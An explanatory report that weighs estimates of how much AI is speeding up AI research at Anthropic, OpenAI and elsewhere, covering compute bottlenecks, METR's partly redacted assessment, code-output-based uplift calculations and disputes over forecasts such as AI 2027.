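Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ directly in 2025. They collected headcounts, wages, chip prices and estimates of compute for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Assuming that companies minimise their costs, they inferred σ from how the ratio of chips to researchers changed as prices moved. With total research compute as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58, which implies easy substitution and no ceiling. With the number of near-frontier experiments as the input, they estimated it at −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the margin of error includes zero, and if σ is zero, extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments.

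The result flips because the prices of compute and near-frontier experiments moved in opposite directions. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per researcher, which looks like substitution. But the largest models grew so fast that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive, and companies paid the higher price instead of running fewer experiments.

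The second estimate has a serious flaw. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the ratio of research compute to training compute, from OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the data could hardly have shown companies running fewer of them. They still preferred the second estimate because the first changed when they accounted for the size of training runs. It shouldn't have changed if total compute were the right input. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Giving teams random amounts of each would provide better evidence but would be expensive.

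Even if near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck, a company could train its largest models with a hundredth of the compute, so that the same chips could run 100 times as many experiments at that scale. Algorithms have recently become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, it would take just over four years to make up for the hundredfold cut in compute. If progress were 20 times faster, it would take about two and a half months. This approach would fail if the methods that matter only work on large models, which might be true of human feedback.

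### Slow and fast companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland compare three imaginary companies instead of using formulas. Greenblatt is a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and Lifland is a forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The chips in the table are H100s, a widely used Nvidia model.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
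|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Like the median employee at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company that hired fast | Like the world's 100 best |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

All three have the same total compute. AutomatedCorp stands for a company with 10 million chips and one calendar year, whose AI staff work 50 times as fast as people. The year therefore seems like 50 years to them, and the chips seem 50 times slower.

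Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need about a tenth of a year at most to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week, since SlowCorp's staff are few, ordinary and very short of time. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar, except that the workforce grows 50-fold instead of fivefold. AutomatedCorp should therefore progress at least about 10x as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20x.

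The best objection is that losing thinking can slow progress much more than gaining it speeds progress up, as a compute bottleneck would cause. Someone can therefore agree that SlowCorp would make very little progress and still expect little from AutomatedCorp. With ρ at −0.4, cutting thinking to a hundredth makes progress about 26x slower, while multiplying it by 100 makes progress only 3.9x faster.

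Greenblatt and Lifland expected this objection and ask why today's balance of researchers and computing power should be special. Aliens who had the same chips but thought 50 times slower than people could use the same objection to argue that human-speed researchers would barely help them. Research compute has also grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, and at no point did adding compute or people stop being useful. This is a good answer if progress depends on total compute, but a weaker one if it depends on near-frontier experiments. The aliens would also have more chips than their staff knew how to use, whereas at least one of the researchers in Forethought's interviews described experiments waiting for chips.

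A smaller objection is that AI companies have built their methods around the present ratio of staff to chips. SlowCorp would do badly partly because those methods don't suit it. A company that had always worked under SlowCorp's conditions would do better, so the thought experiment probably exaggerates the first gap. Large workforces also duplicate work. Greenblatt suggests that, on a harsh assumption, having 50 times as many workers might help only as much as making the existing ones 5 times faster.

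### The argument over *AI 2027*

The essay described in the opening section, which called *AI 2027* a bet against Amdahl's law, was mainly about the size of the forecast's speedups. The next table compares those speedups with the forecast's median times between milestones.

| Milestone reached | Assumed speedup | Years to the next milestone without AI | Years at the assumed speed |
|---|---|---|---|
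| Superhuman coder | 5x | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25x | 19 | 0.8 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250x | 95 | 0.4 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000x | | |

The last column holds each speedup constant until the next milestone. Under that simplification, about 117 years of work takes less than two.

*AI 2027* allows for bottlenecks. Its superhuman coders are 30 times as numerous as the company's engineers and finish coding tasks 30 times as fast, but it estimates that they speed up research only 5x. It also argues that an AI can speed up research without speeding up every part. If writing the code for experiments takes half of researchers' time, an AI that is no faster at that but chooses much better experiments could still more than double the pace of research.

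*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* answers that this works when progress is the product of two things, but AI research has a great many. In the discussion that followed, its author gave an example. Suppose there are 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI helps greatly with 190 of them but hardly at all with the other ten. Those ten are at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100x faster. He also thought that AI would learn to choose experiments well long after it learned to carry them out.

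One of *AI 2027*'s authors replied that the analysis still held because it already accounted for such bottlenecks, although he stressed that the numbers were very uncertain. Another commenter replied that the ten activities don't set the limit, because *AI 2027* defines its superhuman researcher as having no weak spot that could hold research up. Even those activities would therefore go 30 times as fast. The same commenter imagined billions of copies of the 1,000 best mathematicians, thinking at 1,000 times human speed, and argued that nobody would expect the many activities in mathematics to hold them up. The Amdahl argument against *AI 2027* therefore depends on compute, which the original essay said little about.

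Optimists rely on research judgment to make up for scarce computing power. One commenter guessed that the median employee at an AI company gets a tenth as much out of the same compute as the best employee does. On that scale, an AI that surpassed the best employee by twice the gap between the median and the best would get 100 times as much as that employee. The guess may be about right for people, but nobody has tested whether the scale continues past them. If noise in the results limits how well anyone can choose experiments, as one Forethought researcher believed, the scale may end soon after the best people.

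### Greenblatt's rule

Greenblatt uses a simple rule to convert faster researchers into faster progress:

overall speedup ≈ (labour speedup)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

This is the CES function at σ = 1, with a weight of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute. Doubling both inputs doubles the pace of research. Doubling labour alone multiplies it by about 1.46, and doubling compute alone by about 1.37. If compute doesn't grow, a 2x overall speedup needs researchers to be about 3.5x as productive, because 3.5^0.55 is about 2.

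For small gains, the choice of σ matters little. With the same weights and σ at 0.71, the figure for manufacturing, a 3.5x gain in labour still produces an overall speedup of about 1.8x. The rule is much less reliable for large gains because the speedup it predicts has no upper limit. It gives 42x for the 900-fold increase in Forethought's scenario, double the highest estimate from the interviews. No experiment has measured the two exponents.

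Even so, the rule implies that the speedups in *AI 2027* would need far more effective labour. With fixed compute, a 5x speedup takes about 19 times as much, a 25x speedup about 350 times as much, and a 2,000x speedup about a million times as much. The AI's better judgment counts toward these multiples, along with its speed and numbers.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Better AI helps researchers find better algorithms, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would keep accelerating even if the company stopped adding people and chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

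- how much algorithms improve when research effort rises, in the long run;
- how much research effort rises when AI gains one point on the index;
- how many points AI gains when algorithms improve.

They estimate the first number at 1, because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled. A 15% improvement in algorithms therefore needs to be followed by about 15% more effort, or the next improvement will take longer. They put the third number at 6.5, so algorithms have to improve by a little over 15% to gain one point. Together, these estimates imply that the loop sustains itself if each point makes research at least 15% more productive.

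Cunningham and colleagues then compare this threshold with experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when evidence that AI sped up engineers was still inconclusive. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported working 4x as productively with AI. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold. To clear it, staff would have needed to be more than nine times as productive.

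The 4x figure comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also measures people's productivity, which is only part of research effort. By Greenblatt's rule, a 4x gain in labour multiplies the overall pace by 2.1, or less than 5% per point.

The threshold is uncertain and could be lower or higher. The figure of 3x a year for algorithms covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of 10x a year for the whole process, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would then exceed it. The threshold would be higher if research effort is growing faster, as it may be. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort now grows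 fivefold a year and algorithms still improve threefold, the threshold rises to about 23%.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. Suppose the first eight points made researchers 1.3x as productive and the next eight raised that to 4x. Each of the later points would then raise productivity by 15%, which is at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably increasing, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

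They also explain how an acceleration could start and then stop. They cite research finding that algorithms have improved 2.5x a year for the largest models but only 1.5x a year for small ones, so progress may slow if companies can't keep enlarging their training runs. Acceleration can also stop because AI improves some algorithms and not others. If AI finds ever better algorithms for a process that uses half of the training compute but none for the rest, Amdahl's law limits the saving to half of the compute, and the acceleration stops until AI can improve the rest too.

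## Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI laboratories

AI companies now publish figures on how much AI speeds up their own work. The largest, 52x, is for a single program. Researchers at Anthropic report working about 12x faster with the company's best internal model, but a calculation based on how much code they write gives a speedup closer to 2.5x. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9x as fast as before October 2025. Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions before publication, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

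### What Anthropic counts

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, examined this figure in a July 2026 note. The figure is an average per active contributor, meaning anyone who added code in the previous twelve months, and it counts useful and useless lines equally. The average would fall if many salespeople started writing a little code, and rise if occasional contributors stopped, but Kwa doubts that changes in who contributes explain much of the increase.

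The 52x figure comes from a test in which Claude had to speed up a program that trains a model. Claude's version ran 52 times as fast as the original, but research as a whole did not speed up by that much. If a company spent 5% of its computing time on such a program, a 52x improvement would make its computing only 1.05 times as fast overall. Companies have also already tuned the programs they use most, so the same effort would probably speed those up less.

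The third figure is a share of work. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a piece of work when it carries out most of it under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the 26% depends partly on how accurately Claude rates its own work. Converting it into a speedup would also require knowing how long the work would have taken people. If the 26% were a share of the original working time and Claude took no time, Amdahl's formula would give a speedup of 1.35x. The actual speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps with much of the other 74%.

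A controlled experiment gives a better estimate of how much a newer model speeds up a single step. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot trial in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further for a particular purpose). METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

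Everyone in this trial did the same task and nobody had to work without AI, which avoids the main problems of METR's trials with programmers. But the trial compares two AI models, so the 1.8x is the gain from a better model and leaves out any speedup Opus 4.6 already provided. Running time is also easy to measure, and AI tends to do well on tasks with such clear results.

### From lines of code to a researcher's output

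Kwa tried to work out how much AI speeds up researchers if they produce eight times as much code. He assumed that coding took half of their time before AI, which was roughly the median of what people he asked considered reasonable. If research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, as Amdahl's formula assumes, then making coding instantaneous would give researchers twice as many hours for everything else. They would finish twice as much research and need only twice as much code. With fixed proportions, an eightfold increase in code is therefore impossible unless coding originally took at least 87.5% of their time or people are writing code that their research doesn't need.

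Kwa then used the CES formula for researcher uplift, in which σ measures how easily code replaces other work. At σ = 1, researchers still spend half their hours coding, so AI must have made coding 8x faster for them to produce eight times as much code. Their uplift is then the square root of 8, or 2.83x. The next table gives his results for other values of σ, with the same eightfold increase in code.

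| σ | How much faster AI makes coding | Share of hours now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift hardly changes with σ because the eightfold rise in code output already limits what could have happened. If code is a poor substitute for other work, people could have written that much only if AI made coding extremely fast, and they then spent most of their hours on other work. If code is a good substitute, a much smaller speedup is enough, because people moved almost all their time to coding. This stability is partly luck, because the effect of σ in Kwa's equations nearly cancels when code output rises by about 7.4x, which is close to 8x.

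The result depends much more on the share of time that coding took before AI. At σ = 1, an eightfold rise in code gives an uplift of 2x if coding took a third of the time, and 4.3x if it took 70%. Kwa keeps the share at half and says that a fuller analysis should vary it.

He also infers that σ is at least 0.5, since lower values imply that researchers now spend hardly any time coding. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues fitted to the stages of software production on GitHub. At 0.25, AI would have had to make coding about 270 times faster, and researchers would now spend under 2% of their hours on it. The two estimates cover different people and tools, so σ could be higher at Anthropic. Alternatively, much of Anthropic's extra code may be of little use, in which case the eightfold figure is weak evidence about σ.

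Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. He first notes that AI probably helps most with the code that matters least. In one version of the model, AI speeds up low-stakes coding 27x but high-stakes coding only 3x. Researcher uplift then falls to between 2.33x and 2.66x.

AI may also write more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a rough central estimate of 1.83. Dividing Anthropic's 8-fold increase in code per person by 1.83 leaves about a 4.4-fold increase, which lowers the estimated uplift to between 1.84x and 2.08x. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this, because AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level. It then rose to 5.8 and 8 times that level in the next two quarters. He isn't sure, though, because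 people who get more code than they can read may let it bloat.

A harder problem is code that nobody would have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a program that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks and code that redoes all the project's statistics for one sanity check. Such code may be worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. Researchers may also write it because coding with AI is fun. The formulas assume that people divide their time in whatever way produces the most research, so they count enjoyable but useless code as valuable.

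Kwa's best guess is that coding agents alone give an uplift of about 2.5x. This is his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. He notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did. Under Greenblatt's rule for converting researchers' gains into overall speed, an uplift of 2.83x would make the whole laboratory 1.77x faster, and 2.5x would make it about 1.66x faster.

The true figure could also be higher, because the calculation assumes that AI helps only with coding. If AI made the other half of the work just 1.3x faster, the uplift would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x, or about 1.9x overall. METR also estimates a 1.9x acceleration at Anthropic, but this is weak confirmation, since the two figures would not match if the guess about coding time were slightly different.

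### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data to see whether the company's models were improving faster and whether AI was the reason. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces METR's list of what it saw (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). The list includes scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently the company trained its models, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys of productivity. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic held back a few items that it considered too sensitive.

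In exchange for this access, Anthropic could cut any non-public information from the published version of METR's report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions and to disclose whether findings depended on the missing parts.

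Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speedup would help other companies go faster and harm Anthropic commercially. His argument is reasonable, but readers have to rely on METR's judgment. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

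The published analysis relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A set of notes titled *Epoch AI* describes how the two differ. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal tests with the public ones, so a given score doesn't mean the same thing on both indexes.

METR fitted separate growth rates to Anthropic's scores before and since October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, so Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously would have in two. The table compares this with other estimates. Its 1.4x figure and range by method come from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), and its last row comes from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

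| Estimate | New pace relative to old |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on its own index | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| METR's overall judgment for October 2026 | about 2x, possibly 1.3x or 3x |
| Range from other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4x |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7x |

METR's figure is higher than the one Anthropic published with Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, whose training finished between July and October 2026. thezvi argues that the unreleased models rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then continued at its old rate, as someone looking only at released models could conclude.

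The 95% interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in fitting the trend. METR's wider range of 1.3x to 3x is its judgment of how wrong the whole estimate might be. Most tasks in the index have answers that are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster on these than on open-ended work. Infobae also reports METR's concern that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. The 1.9x gain on this index therefore probably overstates how much faster AI's usefulness grew.

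METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and calls this estimate very uncertain. If progress became 1.9x as fast, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7x as fast. Researchers already used some AI in the baseline period, so the speedup over no AI at all could be a little larger. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Training compute could still have kept growing at its old pace and contributed as much to progress as before.

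The employees METR interviewed said that AI mostly helps people with their research rather than doing research alone, though METR saw signs that independent work by AI would soon matter more. METR also looked for anything that would stop progress over the next 12 months, such as too little experiment compute, training compute or data, or algorithms becoming harder to improve. It found no evidence of significant bottlenecks, but it isn't confident in that finding because its understanding of them changed several times during the assessment as more details arrived. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, which makes it one of the hardest parts of the assessment for outsiders to judge.

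### Staff who report working 12 times faster

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees reported that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express reports that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because a gain in one person's productivity isn't the same as a gain in the company's.

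METR had made similar complaints before. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February report on the risks of its own AI, METR (2026) objected to the size of an earlier staff survey, the wording of its questions and how finely they distinguished between answers. METR also cited its own research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

Amdahl's formula can reconcile 12x with 1.9x. If AI speeds up 52% of the process by 12x and leaves the other 48% alone, the process takes 0.48 + 0.52/12, or about 0.52 of the old time, and runs 1.9x faster. But nobody measured the 52%, which was chosen to give 1.9x. A 4x speedup on 63% of the work, a 3x speedup on 71% or instant completion of 47% would also give 1.9x. The calculation also relies on the 12x figure, which METR distrusts, and treats a rate of improvement on tests as though it were the time a project takes.

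Greenblatt's rule gives a different result because it assumes that researchers can partly make up for scarce compute. With compute unchanged, a true 12x gain for researchers would speed up the whole laboratory by about 3.9x, roughly twice the 1.9x that METR found. Under the rule, a 1.9x speedup requires a researcher gain of about 3.2x, and the 1.7x that METR credits to AI requires about 2.6x. Both gains are close to Kwa's estimates from the code. If the rule is roughly right, scarce compute explains only part of the gap between 12x and 1.9x, and people's answers must also be too high or measure something other than research output.

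Timing may also explain part of the gap. The 12x describes work in October with the newest model, while the 1.9x describes progress over a whole year. If the newest model finished training that autumn, it can hardly have helped to build the models that METR measured. If AI's effect on the pace of research rose steadily from 1.2x to 2.6x over the year, for example, the average would be 1.9x. If this explanation is right, more of the gain that staff report would appear in models released in 2027.

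Employees could also be reporting gains in speed rather than value. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median gain was 3x in speed but 1.4x to 2x in value. If the 12x figure overstates value by a similar proportion, the gain in value would be about 6x to 8x, still far more than 2.6x. Ordinary overestimation probably accounts for some of the remaining gap.

### Other causes of faster progress

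The estimate is lower, at 1.4x, when other companies' models are included, which suggests that Anthropic's gain may be partly catching up. A company that starts behind the leaders can improve quickly by adopting methods that others have already proved. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record to this effect. If METR's 80% also applied to the 1.4x, AI would have sped up progress by only about 1.3x.

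The 1.4x estimate may be too low. METR could see Anthropic's unreleased models but not those of other companies, and the acceleration shows most clearly in unreleased models. Other companies also use AI in their research, so their progress isn't a clean baseline for progress without AI.

Naam cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster spending and growth in other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, but left open how much came from AI. This may be consistent with METR's finding on training compute, because a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments while its training runs grow at their usual rate. Some of the spending may also have paid for AI agents, in which case the same gain could be attributed to either money or AI.

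Changes in training methods could also help explain the faster growth after October 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first of these appeared in late 2024, during the period that METR used for comparison. They would have raised the earlier growth rate too, so they can explain the gap only if they raised growth even more after October 2025. That is possible, especially on tests with answers that a computer can check.

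These explanations do not rule out an effect from AI, but they make the 80% less certain than the 1.9x. Dividing credit among causes requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI, and no company has tried to make one.

### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic has a safety threshold at a sustained 2x acceleration due to AI, so the difference between 1.8x and 2.1x matters in practice. In April 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes Anthropic's tests of the model, put the effect "well short of" such a doubling. It attributed the gains mainly to engineering and much less to research judgment. Kwa points out that this is compatible with his higher figure, because Anthropic estimated the pace of the whole laboratory and he estimated the output of a researcher.

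In its public risk report in August, Anthropic claimed a significant speedup, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2x. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97x. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

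According to KSL, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration at the time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed its early warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe they posed was low. A single indicator at 1.97x doesn't settle whether the threshold was crossed, because a short burst of progress isn't a sustained doubling and some of it may have had other causes.

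Thezvi reports that Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x. Anthropic still had not reported a sustained 2x, and the 1.7x published with Haiku 5.5 was below that threshold. Earlier estimates were often lower. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, although he expects a far larger speedup once AI can do all the research.

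Responding to METR's assessment on 5 November, McCandlish agreed with many of its conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks and explain where the company stood against its safety policy.

### OpenAI's records of real tasks

OpenAI publishes more about how often its agents succeed. The November 2026 update to its *Research acceleration* estimates their success rates on research tasks, grouped by how long each task would have taken a person.

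| Length of task for a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at this level of reliability had at least roughly doubled in seven months.

An agent that succeeds 46% of the time can save time if people can spot its failures quickly. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, checking the agent's work takes half an hour, and a person redoes the whole task if the agent failed. At March's success rate of 23%, the average task takes 2.8 hours of human time, a speedup of 1.07x. At October's rate of 46%, it takes about 2.1 hours, a speedup of 1.4x. If checking took an hour and a half, the agent would slow people down even at October's rate, because the average task would take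 3.1 hours.

The success rate also varies by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run trained models. OpenAI calls this uplift "jagged" and concludes that people remain central to its research.

Researchers at OpenAI are using agents far more heavily. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, up 62% in a month, and the top tenth used at least $23,000. This shows how much AI work researchers want when their employer pays for it, but it doesn't measure the results. A researcher who sets ten agents to work on the same problem uses ten times as much AI without getting ten times the result.

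OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. By Greenblatt's rule, losing 30% of compute would slow research to about 0.85 times its former pace, so agents worth that much compute must speed up research overall by about 1.17x. Losing 40% of staff would slow it to about 0.76 times its former pace, which implies a 1.32x speedup.

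Both are well below Anthropic's 1.9x, although the companies measured different things. The gap between OpenAI's two answers suggests that either the rule's weights don't fit these teams or people find such trades hard to judge. Still, asking people what they would give up may discourage exaggeration more than asking how productive they feel.

### Naam's case that the forecasts are wrong

Naam uses OpenAI's records, and similar ones from Google, to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in a real laboratory. He estimates that the longest task an agent completes 80% of the time is about nine minutes long in Google's data and 16 minutes in OpenAI's. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for impossible or ambiguous requests and for failures in the agents' tools.

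In METR's tests, the same measure had been about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Forecasters then extrapolated from capability scores to newer models. Naam calculates that such estimates are 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's, and that the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real figure grew much more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* predicted.

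Some of the gap comes from how people measure a task's length. METR's benchmark uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, but OpenAI's researchers are specialists who know their own code. METR estimated that such experts could be up to ten times faster. A tenfold correction would still leave a gap of about three to four times. Researchers may also give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hold down the measured success rate even if the agents could do last year's jobs much better.

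Naam's evidence is strongest against forecasts that AI will soon do long research projects alone. METR found that Anthropic's research sped up mainly because AI helped people. An agent that completes 46% of three-hour tasks falls far short of Naam's 80% standard but can still save a researcher a lot of time.

The dispute matters more for the next few years. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the AI safety organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolates Anthropic's measure of the work Claude leads. As quoted by thezvi, he expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and thinks near-full automation by the end of that year is plausible. An agent that can't reliably finish 16 minutes of work would need constant supervision to lead research, and supervision would then become the slow step. Todd's extrapolation could still be right if reliability improves quickly or agents learn to catch their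 own mistakes. OpenAI's figures show that success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, but Naam's show much slower progress at the 80% level.
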